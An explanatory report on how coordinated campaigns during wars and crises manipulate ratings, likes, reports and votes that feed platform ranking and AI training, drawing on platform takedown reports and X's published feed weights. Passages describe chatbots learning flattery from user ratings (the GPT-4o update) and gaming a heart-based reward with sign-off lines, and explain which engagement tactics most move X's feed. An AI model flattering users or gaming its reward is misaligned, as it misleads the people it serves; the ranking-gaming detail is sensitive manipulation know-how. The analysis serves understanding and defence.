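# Crowd Manipulation of Ranking and Training Signals During Geopolitical Crises

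## How crowd signals reach ranking systems and AI models

Online platforms decide what to show people, and in what order, partly from ranking signals, which are recorded user actions such as likes, shares, star ratings, votes and complaints. Many of these records later become training signals, meaning data from which a model learns. During wars and international crises, volunteers, governments and hired operators try to push these signals in one direction. In a coordinated campaign, many accounts follow a shared plan. Those accounts may belong to sincere people, paid people or fake identities, and their likes look much the same in a database.

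Restaurant reviews became one such signal early in the war in Ukraine. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, a Twitter account claiming to belong to the hacker group Anonymous asked its 7.6 million followers to find a Russian restaurant or business on Google Maps and write a review explaining what was happening in Ukraine. It recommended five stars, or one star if the Russian state owned the business. *The Google Maps 'guerilla war' spreading news of the invasion inside Russia* (Bateman, 2022) quoted a review of a Moscow McDonald's that read, "The food is good, but the war in Ukraine is not." Ukraine's "IT Army", a volunteer group trying to counter Russian propaganda, spread the same call. Google soon stopped accepting new reviews for places in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, according to The Independent's *Google Maps suspends reviews as Russian landmarks flooded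 with photos*.

The organisers used reviews to reach readers in Russia, which had begun to block foreign news sites and social networks. But each review also carried a star rating, which Google Maps ordinarily includes in a business's average. A message about the war posted as a review of a burger restaurant therefore also rated the restaurant, whether or not the writer cared about its food.

### The path of a signal

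A signal starts with a user's action, such as liking a post, filing a complaint or giving a star rating. The platform stores the action with the account, the item and the time, then combines many such records into an average, a count or a history of each account's actions. A ranking system uses the result to order posts, places or search results, sometimes within seconds. Much later, a developer may also train a model on the stored records.

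False ratings are easier to remove from a ranking than from a trained model. A platform that discovers a thousand of them can delete them and recompute the average. If a model has already been trained on them, deleting the records doesn't change the model, and the developer has to retrain it, correct it or go back to an older version.

Crowd signals enter AI systems by four main routes, which differ considerably in how many people and machines process the signals before they reach the model.

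**Engagement that trains recommenders.** A recommender is a model that picks items for a particular person. X (formerly Twitter) has published the code behind its "For You" feed. In the May 2026 release, a model predicts how likely the reader is to take each of fifteen actions on a candidate post. Most are welcome, such as liking, replying, reposting or lingering on the post. The unwelcome ones are blocking or muting the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones, then ranks posts by the sum. X has removed nearly all hand-written relevance rules, so the model learns what is relevant from sequences of user engagement.

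This makes a crowd's influence less direct than in a simple tally, where a thousand extra likes add a thousand to the score. In X's design, likes from a campaign affect a stranger's feed mainly by changing the model's learned patterns, for instance that accounts with one kind of history tend to like one kind of post. The software also fetches engagement counts for candidate posts, though X does not explain in its description what the ranking does with them. Campaigns can still influence the feed, but the number of fake likes on a post is a poor guide to how far they moved it.

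**Reports that train moderation classifiers.** A moderation classifier is a model that predicts whether a post, message or account breaks a rule. User reports reach these models most directly in email. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) describes filters that learn from user actions, such as marking a message as spam or asking for a sender's mail to reach the inbox. No employee has to agree with the user before the filters learn from the action.

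Social networks usually put a reviewer between user complaints and the training data. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a complaint can lead to a human review, and the company trains its technology on every decision that a reviewer makes. A false complaint therefore contaminates the training data only if the reviewer wrongly upholds it. This gives some protection, but less if reviewers are hurried or the material is in a language or context that they know badly. Meta also handles some user reports with no human involved. Reddit uses a similar approach. Android Authority reported in 2024 that Reddit trains its harassment filter, a large language model, on moderators' actions and on content that the company's own enforcement teams and tools have removed. Reddit's moderators are mostly volunteers who run their own communities, so their actions are still a signal from users, though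 from a smaller group.

**Text and votes that enter training data or search answers.** Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web. A chatbot with a search tool also reads web pages when it answers. A group can therefore reach a model through either route by posting text, without rating anything. Votes also matter because they help determine which text people and search engines see, and because developers can use them as a rough mark of quality when choosing what to collect. Placing material in training data to change what a model does is called data poisoning. As far as anyone knows, the war reviews of 2022 did not have this aim, but those that stay online can be collected or read like any other text.

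Conversations are a second source of text. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on what people type into it, unless they opt out, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Most chatbots let users rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Pressing one can give the developer more than the rating itself. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation around a rated answer, even when the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy for Claude, under which the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's identity, and may train models on it.

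### How a rating becomes a change in a model

Preference tuning uses people's comparisons or ratings of answers to make a model more likely to produce the preferred ones. It comes late in a chatbot's training, when the model can already write fluently. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's developers have the model write several responses to a prompt, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, this shifts the model's behaviour towards whatever the scores favour.

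Developers can't hire enough people to score every trial answer, so they commonly train a second model, called the reward model, to do it. The reward model is trained on answers that people have already judged, and it learns to predict how people would judge a new one. Its predictions then serve as scores for training the chatbot. A user who presses a feedback button therefore affects the chatbot only indirectly. The rating adds one example to the reward model's training data, which influences how the reward model scores answers that the user never saw.

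Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a single emoji to train Meta's AI chatbot. Users can react to an answer with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers gathered a million examples, raised the proportion of hearted answers to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that an answer would earn a heart. They combined its score with helpfulness and safety scores based on expert annotators' judgments. In a live test, the version of the chatbot with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none, and its tone was more positive and bubbly. When optimized too strongly for hearts, models also learned to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which earn hearts without making the answer more helpful.

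Two details of that experiment matter for campaigns. About 10% of the million examples, or 100,000 answers, were hearted, which is a small number compared with the user base of a Meta product. Han and colleagues also described user feedback as "occasionally adversarial" but left the adversarial examples in, after a light filter had achieved little, and relied on the safety score to restrain the model. That approach makes sense against users who reward dangerous replies, which was the problem they faced. It seems much less promising against users who reward one government's account of a war, since such a reply need not be unsafe in any way that a safety score would detect.

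Honest ratings can also distort a model's behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward that kept flattery down. OpenAI described no coordinated campaign. Users tend to like agreement, and the model was trained on that preference along with everything else in the ratings.

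### Names for the tactics

Some terms for group action online have stricter meanings in company rules than in everyday use. Brigading is a group converging on a target to swamp it with comments, votes or harassment. Meta's rule applies only when the group intends to harass or silence someone. Mass reporting is the coordinated filing of complaints against an account or post to get it restricted or removed. Meta's rule covers this only when the group is trying to get the material taken down incorrectly, so a hundred people who agree to report a real death threat do not break it.

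Review bombing is a burst of ratings or reviews prompted by a cause rather than by experience of the thing reviewed. The ratings can be high or low, so the 2022 call, which recommended five stars, counts as review bombing even though the term suggests one-star ratings.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) is Meta's term for networks that work together and use false identities to mislead people. The current definition, in Meta's policy *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. An older version also required that they seek mainly to manipulate public debate. Journalists often use the term much more broadly, for any suspicious surge of activity.

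### Genuine accounts and coordinated actions

People discussing these campaigns often conflate whether the accounts are genuine, meaning that the people behind them are who they appear to be, with whether the accounts follow a shared plan. Neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

Both fake accounts and real people can carry out coordinated manipulation, though fake accounts are the more familiar case. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Meta removed 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it tied to operators in Iran, some of them posing as everyday Americans. Gleicher's *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* described a network in Vietnam that Meta removed in 2021 for filing hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against critics of the government. The network relied mainly on authentic accounts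 and on duplicates, meaning extra accounts of the same people, so a search for invented identities would have missed much of it.

Real people can also carry out a plan without knowing whose it is. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* mentions Russian use of freelance social media managers who were unaware of the operation they were serving. People also respond sincerely to calls whose origin is unclear. David Betz, a professor of war at King's College London, told Bateman that the Google Maps campaign felt like something dreamed up by a British Army information unit, but he gave no evidence. Even if he was right, somebody in Warsaw or Toronto who read the call, agreed with it and spent an evening writing to strangers in Khabarovsk would still have been a real person expressing a sincere view.

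Thousands of people can act alike without planning to, because they saw the same footage on the same morning. In a chart of likes per minute, their activity may be hard to tell from a coordinated campaign.

Platforms forbid deception more readily than coordination, and with reason, since petitions, boycotts and protests are all coordinated. But a ranking system treats a star rating as evidence about a restaurant, and a review about an invasion is bad evidence about the restaurant, however truthful and sincere it is. A model trained on that review would learn something false about the food. Google's decision to keep these ratings out of the average can therefore be right even if the reviewers were right to post them.

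### Why crises make the problem harder

The most obvious difference between a crisis and an ordinary week is the volume of posts. *Reviewing War* (Moreno, Pastrana and colleagues, 2023) found that new posts on Tripadvisor rose nearly a hundredfold in the early days of the war. Google's automated checks on Maps look for patterns such as a sudden run of one-star or five-star reviews, or unusual activity around one place. Such a spike may well come from bought ratings in an ordinary week, but crowds of real people produce the same spike in the first week of a war, so a detector that relies on surges is much less able to distinguish real reviewers from paid ones.

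A classifier for a new kind of content starts with low confidence and becomes accurate after learning from thousands of human decisions (Meta, 2022). Those decisions do not yet exist for a newly named weapon, a new slur or a disputed video of an explosion, so the first few signals have a large effect, which favours organised groups. Their influence depends on the coordinated share, the fraction of all signals on an item that comes from a coordinated campaign. If fifty coordinated accounts each file a complaint about a video, they supply most of the evidence when there are sixty complaints in total, but only 1% when there are five thousand.

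Strong, sincere opinions make the signals even harder to interpret. Even in calmer times, some people flag posts to register a social or political objection, and others coordinate to get a post punished, according to the review of earlier research in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024). War gives far more people a reason to do both. A complaint that a post is "violent" may then mean that it is violent or that the person flagging it objects to which side's dead it shows, and the reporting form doesn't distinguish between the two.

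Finally, platforms have to act before they can check whether crowd signals are genuine. Meta sends content to reviewers partly according to how fast it is spreading. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but a campaign that speeds up a post can also move it up the queue. The company has since been testing more advanced AI systems for enforcement, in part to respond faster to real-world events, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026. Responding faster helps if the system's early judgments are good, but judgments made early in a crisis rest on the least evidence.

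In 2022, Google closed reviews for three entire countries, which stopped messages about the war but also blocked ordinary reviews of places such as a hotel in Minsk or a café in Lviv. Tripadvisor was more selective. It suspended reviews for listings that it thought activists might target, and sent people who wanted to discuss the war to its forums.

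## Who runs these campaigns and what platform reports reveal

Getting a thousand accounts to like the same post takes people or software to do the liking, a way to tell them which post to like, and accounts that the platform has not yet closed. Volunteer groups, state-aligned operations and hired firms meet these needs in different ways, which affects what the public learns because platforms mostly report on campaigns that use false identities.

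### Volunteers with their own accounts

The IT Army of Ukraine, which helped spread the call for Google Maps reviews, began on 26 February 2022 with a tweet from Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation. He invited people with digital skills to join a Telegram channel where administrators would post tasks. About 300,000 accounts followed the channel at its peak. Most tasks involved overloading Russian websites with traffic, but some needed no skill, such as reporting YouTube channels that supported the invasion. Volunteers used their own computers and social media accounts. The organisers didn't hire or register anyone, so they couldn't reliably tell how many followers carried out a given task.

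Two Israeli tools gave volunteers more precise instructions. Act.IL, an app launched in 2017 with backing from an Israeli university and pro-Israel groups in the United States, assigned "missions" such as commenting on a particular post, signing a petition or reporting a video. Users earned points for completing them. Words of Iron, a website that appeared after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, directed supporters to posts to boost or report and gave them replies to copy.

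For a ranking system, a mission differs from a general appeal mainly in how concentrated the activity is. The call for restaurant reviews let each volunteer choose a business, which spread the reviews over many listings. A mission with a link sends everyone to one post, perhaps within an hour or two, so a few hundred people may make up most of the commenters. Ready-made replies save volunteers time but leave the same sentences under many posts.

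Most people who use such tools are who they appear to be. Readers wouldn't know that an app had sent people to comment, which is a fair complaint about the practice, but this is a much smaller deception than inventing the commenters.

### State-aligned operations

From the outside, Cyber Front Z looked like a Russian counterpart to the IT Army. It recruited openly on Telegram soon after the invasion, and its administrators presented the work as a patriotic duty to answer Ukrainian and Western narratives. The St Petersburg news outlet Fontanka exposed it ten days after it began recruiting, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber Front Z, a Russian troll operation ousted from Facebook, was clumsy*.

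A troll farm, an organised group that posts under false identities, was behind the appeal. Its operators left pro-Russian comments on posts by influencers and news media across eight services, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) explained in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Second Quarter 2022* that Meta had connected the activity to people who previously worked with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for running fake accounts. They found little sign that the campaign had rallied much genuine support.

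Meta removed 45 Facebook accounts and 1,037 Instagram accounts. Most had no distinct personality, and automated systems had already disabled many of them before investigators linked them to the campaign. The Telegram channel stayed up and had 110,692 subscribers in August 2022. Neither figure measures how many people did the work, since one operator can run dozens of accounts and a subscriber may only read.

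The operators were not always diligent. Some accounts posted pro-Ukrainian comments copied from groups that Cyber Front Z opposed, and Meta suspected that individual workers might be undermining the project from within. Meta also thought the operation faked engagement, possibly to impress its funders. Volunteer campaigns mostly avoid this problem, whereas paid workers may care more about the numbers they report to their boss than about persuading anyone.

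In other cases a state body is easier to identify. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) attributes one network to the media wing of the Pakistani military. Its operators posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a Pakistani province with a long-running insurgency, and used stolen photographs of people in regional dress. They used AI tools to choose targets, write in English and Urdu, and generate video interviews with realistic but fictitious reporters. The network was small, with 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts, and it targeted Pakistan's own population.

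The March report also covers an Iranian operation that used separate accounts to write posts and to promote them. A few carefully built "creator" accounts, including a supposed American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, posted criticism of Israel and US foreign policy. A larger ring of simpler "amplifier" accounts liked, shared and commented on these posts to make them look popular. After Meta removed the network, the operators came back with hastily made accounts. Some lay dormant, and the active ones did almost nothing except comment, often in conversations about protests inside Iran. Commenting takes much less preparation than building a convincing persona, so it suits operators who expect to lose their accounts quickly.

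State-aligned campaigns can also gain credibility by hiring real people. The freelancers mentioned earlier, who worked on Russian campaigns apparently without knowing it, were social media managers in African countries, some with profiles on the job site Upwork. The larger of two such cases in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), published in December, involved 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages posing as local news outlets. About 621,400 accounts followed the Pages, and the network spent around $107,300 on advertising.

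The freelancers worked separately in countries from Mali to South Africa, but they often ran almost identical advertisements within two days of one another and disguised words in the same way, such as writing "4ng0la" for Angola. Meta inferred that somebody was sending them instructions outside its platforms. This arrangement gives the sponsor established accounts and local knowledge, and lets it replace a manager whom Meta removes. It also makes the distinction between genuine and fake accounts less useful, because a real person manages a Page disguised as a news outlet for a hidden sponsor.

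### Hired operators and the supply of accounts

A commercial operation in Israel offered a more automated version of the same service. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) covers the removal of 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts that Meta judged to be working for several clients. The operators built main accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists, and used automated fake accounts to comment on the main accounts' posts. They called this method "Mother-Child".

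The comments came from an AI service that the operators had connected to their software. The model could tailor a reply to each post, so the network didn't need to repeat a stock phrase or employ somebody to write every comment. On behalf of its clients, the network criticised the governments of Iran and Angola, took partisan positions in Togo and Gabon, and spread anti-Muslim messages in France, Britain and Australia. It also used a small group of accounts to target the New York mayoral campaign.

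About 248,000 accounts followed one or more of the Instagram accounts, yet the network spent only about $100 on advertising. It seems to have relied on the feed to find an audience and used the comments to try to rank higher there. This makes it the closest case in Meta's recent reports to manipulation of ranking signals as a paid service, although Meta didn't report how much the comments raised the posts' ranking.

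Accounts are now a product in their own right. Some fake profiles in a network run from France and Spain appear to have come from account farms, businesses that create accounts in bulk. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, which it thinks somebody was storing for later use, when their age would make them look more trustworthy. Meta found them through its work on fraud and did not connect them to any political campaign, but fraudsters and propagandists can use the same accounts. Meta now compares the groups it investigates to "markets rather than campaigns".

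Meta identified some use of generative AI in every influence network it described in August. In December 2025, it had said only that many of the networks it disrupted were at least testing AI. The August finding counts any use, from a generated profile picture to fully automated production, so it doesn't show that AI wrote most of the material. It also covers only networks that Meta caught. The Israeli case shows that a campaign no longer needs many workers to produce varied comments, though it still needs accounts, which remain harder to obtain than text.

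### Opposing sides of the same conflicts

Google's quarterly bulletins cover recent crises more broadly but in little detail. Each entry gives the number of YouTube channels removed and a few words about their political position. Most also give the language, and some name a country to which Google linked the campaign. The table adds up the relevant entries in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026), which covers January to March.

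| Conflict | Channels removed for one side | Channels removed for the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia and Ukraine | 1,559 linked to Russia and critical of Ukraine | 641 supporting Ukraine and critical of Russia |
| Iran and Israel | 106 linked to Iran and critical of Israel | 74 linked to France and supporting Israel |
| Cambodia and Thailand | 397 linked to Cambodia and critical of Thailand | None listed |
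| Pakistan and India | 127 linked to Pakistan and critical of India | None listed |

The totals don't reliably rank countries or sides by dishonesty. Of the 641 pro-Ukrainian channels, Google linked 239 to Ukraine and named no country for the other 402, so the origin of those 402 is uncertain. The blank entries for Thailand and India are even weaker evidence. In the same quarter, Google removed more than a thousand channels linked to India and described them as supporting Indian parties or the government. Some of these channels may well have attacked Pakistan, but a one-line description might not mention it.

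Meta's August report also includes a pro-Ukrainian network of 72 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts, which Meta traced to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria. The network ran invented local news brands in several European languages, argued for military support to Ukraine and attacked politicians its operator considered pro-Russian. One cluster of accounts posted the same narratives in rapid succession, apparently using a script. Meta found no government behind the network, and only about 500 accounts followed its Instagram profiles.

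A Chinese network removed in late 2025 was larger, with 154 Facebook accounts and 23 Pages. Its operators posed as Taiwanese volunteers, and about 93,000 accounts followed the Pages. They invited readers to submit anonymous grievances about public life in Taiwan. The people who answered were real, so some of the complaints the network collected may have been sincere.

Several kinds of operator have targeted Moldova, where a pro-European government faces Russian pressure. In 2025 Meta removed a network that it linked to people in the executive committee of Gagauzia, an autonomous Moldovan region, and suggested they might have used public resources. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) identified at least 25 accounts that appeared to coordinate videos against the government and President Maia Sandu. The videos urged people to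 join protests on 25 March, but these never took place. Nobody knows whether the organisers mainly wanted a crowd in the street or only wanted viewers to think one was coming, so the campaign may not have failed.

Russian operators have increasingly targeted countries outside the war zone. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) describes a pro-Russian influence system that shifted to supporting the invasion of Ukraine and has since begun operating globally again. Meta also found this wider targeting. Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign known mainly for imitating news websites, aimed new material at Hungary before its 2026 election. A linked organisation founded by Moscow's city government promoted a party in Armenia's parliamentary election in June. Accounts and staff assembled for a war can thus be reused in other campaigns long after the initial emergency.

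### What each platform counts

Since Meta began publishing its findings in 2017, it has traced 53 coordinated inauthentic networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. In total, the networks came from 81 countries and targeted at least 135. The United States has been the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France.

These figures count networks, so a group of 24 accounts counts the same as a group of more than a thousand. Counting accounts instead can completely change a country's rank. The entries in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) add up to about 18,500 YouTube channels, roughly half of which belonged to a single network linked to China. Google removed only about a dozen channels linked to Iran, which is second on Meta's list, but 956 in one campaign that supported Azerbaijan and attacked Armenia. A large number of channels doesn't mean a large audience,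 since operators may open thousands because each one reaches so few people.

The country of origin can also mislead. Meta listed the France and Spain network under those countries because it found the operators there, although it thinks they were freelancers probably working for Russians. It traced another network, which promoted Iranian interests in Azerbaijan, to Azerbaijanis living in Iran and Germany. As sponsors hire more people abroad, it will be harder to infer who ordered the work from where it was done.

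TikTok gives more regular detail. TikTok (2024) reported disrupting 15 influence operations with 3,001 accounts in the first four months of 2024. It also announced a dedicated series of reports on covert influence operations, including attempts by removed operators to return. By September 2025 it was making these disclosures monthly, according to TikTok (2025). Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026) reports that TikTok removed 147.7 million fake accounts worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Most fake accounts have no known connection with a political campaign, so this much larger figure is not a measure of propaganda.

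Reddit's most relevant figure is the number of inauthentic votes it revokes, which was close to two million a day in 2026, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. PPC Land explained that Reddit removes these votes from the public tally. This figure is more useful for studying ranking than a list of banned accounts, but it does not separate votes by government operators from votes by commercial marketers, or show how long the votes counted before Reddit removed them.

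X used to be unusually open about state-linked operations. In 2018, when it was still Twitter, it began releasing archives of their posts for outside researchers to study. It stopped after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. X's September 2024 transparency report gave totals for accounts suspended over spam and manipulation but did not describe individual campaigns. Some information about X now comes from its competitors. Meta, for example, traced the Iranian creator and amplifier network to dozens of fake American personas that had been sharing each other's posts on X since 2024.

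### Campaigns that the reports miss

A takedown report can only include what the platform found. Meta told the UK Parliament that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and detected 99.9% of them before any user complained. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught, and a platform could report the same rate while missing half of all fake accounts. The quarterly total has ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion in recent periods, and outsiders can't tell how much of that variation came from changes in attacks rather than in detection. TikTok reports a similar rate, above 98%, for videos that broke its integrity and authenticity rules in the second half of 2025, and that figure has the same limitation.

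Outsiders can test platforms' defences by buying fake engagement and checking how much of it appears. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, did this with comments on advertisements. After 72 hours, Instagram had more than three times the expected number, X had about a quarter of it, YouTube had about a fifth, and TikTok had none. Such a test partly measures the seller's performance, as the surplus on Instagram suggests, and it can't show how well a well-funded state would do. But it is better evidence of how much fake engagement gets through than any platform's own count of what it caught.

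Genuine volunteers are missing from platform reports for a different reason, which is that someone who follows a link from an app and comments under their own name breaks no rule about identity. None of the influence networks in Meta's reports from December 2025 to August 2026 resembles the IT Army or the users of Act.IL. Meta removed African freelancers who had used their authentic accounts, but these freelancers had also evaded its checks on political advertising and returned with fake accounts after earlier removals.

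Meta used to publish more about groups of real people. In 2022 it listed a brigading network in India and a mass-reporting network in Indonesia separately from its cases of inauthentic behaviour. Nimmo and Agranovich said that Meta had developed new measures partly because organised groups were using authentic accounts to break its rules or avoid detection. The three reports since December 2025 have no separate category for brigading or mass reporting, although Meta's rules still forbid both. Their new chapters cover topics such as scams, drug cartels, terrorist organisations and spyware.

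Meta may still be removing brigading and mass-reporting networks. In March 2026 it said it aimed to report comprehensively only on coordinated inauthentic behaviour and selected other subjects based on factors such as severity of harm. The lack of published cases is therefore poor evidence that the tactics have declined, but it leaves researchers with little recent material on the kinds of manipulation that real people can most easily carry out.

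The reports also come out less often than they used to. Meta (2024) lists monthly reports for most of 2020 and 2021 and quarterly ones afterwards, and since December 2025 the company has published twice a year. The longer interval allows more time for analysis, but a short war can begin and end between two reports.

Even a thorough report on a network rarely shows whether the network changed what other people saw. Meta gives follower counts and advertising budgets, and Google's bulletins list removals but not view counts. Follower counts are a poor measure of influence. About 41,000 accounts followed the Iranian creator and amplifier network on Instagram, but Meta found negligible engagement from authentic communities. Meta said that another network, which it attributed to the Russian news aggregator Ruposters, had "significant organic reach", but did not quantify it.

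To estimate the effect on ranking, a researcher would need to know how many people saw a post and how many would have seen it without the coordinated signals. Platforms hold the records needed for this estimate. Vetted researchers can study formerly public content from networks that Meta has removed, but while this content helps them understand the messages, it can't show how the posts would otherwise have ranked. Accounts from operators and platforms may also be biased, because operators want their funders to believe that a campaign worked and platforms want the public to believe that they caught it early.

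The reports also leave open what happens to training data after a takedown. Meta says it filters content from known influence operations out of the training data for its AI models. In December 2025 it also said it was taking steps to block rule-breaking websites, including those of the pro-Russian Portal Kombat network, from training data and from the material its AI retrieves when answering. In describing these measures, which cover text and websites, Meta did not say whether it also deletes removed accounts' likes, comments and complaints from the data used to train its recommenders and moderation classifiers, or corrects models that have already learned from them.

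The gap matters most when a network stays active for years. In late 2025, Meta removed the 727 Facebook and Instagram accounts of the operation that promoted Iranian interests in Azerbaijan. The operation had been active since 2022, so its accounts had about three years to produce signals.

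## How coordinated engagement lifts posts in feeds and trends

X's feed ranks posts by predicted reactions, so a few hundred bought likes may barely change a post's position. To reach strangers, a campaign has to change those predictions, or at least get its post among those the model ranks. Trending topic lists respond more directly to volume, which has made them an easier target.

### The feed score

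When someone opens X, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. The weighted sum that ranks them looks like this:

score = (like weight × probability of a like) + (reply weight × probability of a reply) + …

Facebook's feed also relies on predictions. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists several, including how long a person will probably spend looking at a post. But Meta doesn't publish the weight it gives each prediction, so X is the best place to see how a feed combines them.

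The recommendation weights Twitter first published in 2023 included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Twitter had already changed the file containing them once when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* examined it, and the institute warned that platforms adjust such weights often. In August 2026, X published a much fuller set from its working system, which Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists in detail. A dash in the table marks an action that had no separate weight in 2023.

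| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | — | 4 |
| Send in a private message | — | 5 |
| Copy the link | — | 20 |

X has kept changing its ranking weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, found a like weight of 0.708 in the code around the start of December 2026. The weights for following, private messages and copied links were the same as in August.

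Suppose the model gives a viewer a 2% chance of liking a post, a 0.2% chance of replying and a 0.05% chance of copying the link. With the August weights, the score is:

(0.5 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.002) + (20 × 0.0005) = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03

If a campaign adds a thousand likes but the model still predicts a 2% chance that this viewer will like the post, the score stays at 0.03. If the likes raise that estimate to 5%, the score becomes 0.045, which is 50% higher and may be enough to overtake several competing posts. The copied link contributes as much to the original score as the like does, although its predicted probability is forty times lower. Rare actions need large weights to affect the total, as JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, so a small error in predicting one of them can change the score a lot.

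In August, many readers mistakenly multiplied the weights by the counts shown under posts. The day after the release, X's developers added a code comment explaining that the weights apply to the probabilities that a particular viewer will engage with a post in each way. Advice to campaigners that one copied link "equals" forty likes is wrong for the same reason.

After computing the sum, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. It also reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and none less than 25%. A later step favours variety among the posts near the top. A campaign therefore gains more by spreading its message over several authors and wordings than by flooding the feed from one account or with near-identical posts.

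### Ways into a stranger's feed

A post can't get a score unless an earlier stage selects it. In Twitter's 2023 system, described in *The Algorithm*, simpler models narrowed an enormous pool of posts before a model that needed more computation ranked those that remained. X now finds posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow partly by representing viewers and posts as lists of numbers and looking for close matches. The fifty or so highest-scoring posts remain after scoring, and the viewer gets about 35 of them.

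Likes can directly affect this early selection. X's SimClusters tool sorts users into communities by what they follow and like. According to Twitter's 2023 documentation, a new post started with an empty profile, and each like added that user's interests to it. If forty accounts that usually like football posts like a post about a war, SimClusters starts to match that post with football fans. Forty likes from accounts that only discuss the war would mostly get it recommended to people who already follow the subject. This may be one reason operators value old accounts with ordinary-looking histories.

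The number of likes also seems to matter. According to Mick, a post's first like and its 32nd each give strangers another way to find it. A volunteer channel with thousands of members can easily supply 32 likes, which is more than many posts by small accounts ever get.

X also gives posts that few people have seen a chance to reach more viewers. In August, it could lift one eligible post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a viewer's feed. By December, Mick reports, X had extended this to accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, and early likes helped determine which post got the place. A post loses this chance after two hours or 200 views. If four of the first 200 ordinary viewers like a post, its like rate is 2%. Twenty campaigners who open and like it would raise the rate to 24 in 220, or about 11%. X needs some such mechanism because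 new authors would otherwise struggle to find an audience, but a small group can strongly influence a decision based on so few viewers.

Opponents who reply angrily to a campaign's posts may also help spread them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reported that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said publicly that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait". When people replied angrily to a post, the system showed them more like it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) likewise describes a study in which X's feed wrongly counted outrage as interest. Ten fake accounts that provoke a hundred real people into arguing may therefore achieve more than a hundred that politely agree.

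X's remedy was to favour replies between people who follow each other. Bier called it a 15x boost, but the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it four times as large. The bonus applies only to original posts from accounts that the viewer follows and that follow the viewer back. Fake accounts that follow one another therefore gain nothing from it in a stranger's feed, though an account can gain quite a lot by persuading real people to follow it back.

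Other changes may make crude campaigns harder. X has started labelling posts that press people to reply, share or click. According to its description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count in favour of a post that carries it. Mick could not confirm that this was active, because the final switch isn't in the public code. The label also depends on what the post itself contains, so it can miss a campaign whose instruction to reply is in a Telegram channel. X has also written code for a 70% reduction for strangers' posts that receive more than seven reposts per hundred likes, but has not switched it on.

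In October 2026 Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long users view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). This would make accounts that like a post without opening it less useful for promotion, but it would not hinder volunteers who read what they promote.

### When the predictor learns from the campaign

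Each record in the model's training data combines a viewer's history, a post and the actions that followed. A campaign's accounts also create these records, and the next version of the model learns from any records the platform doesn't remove.

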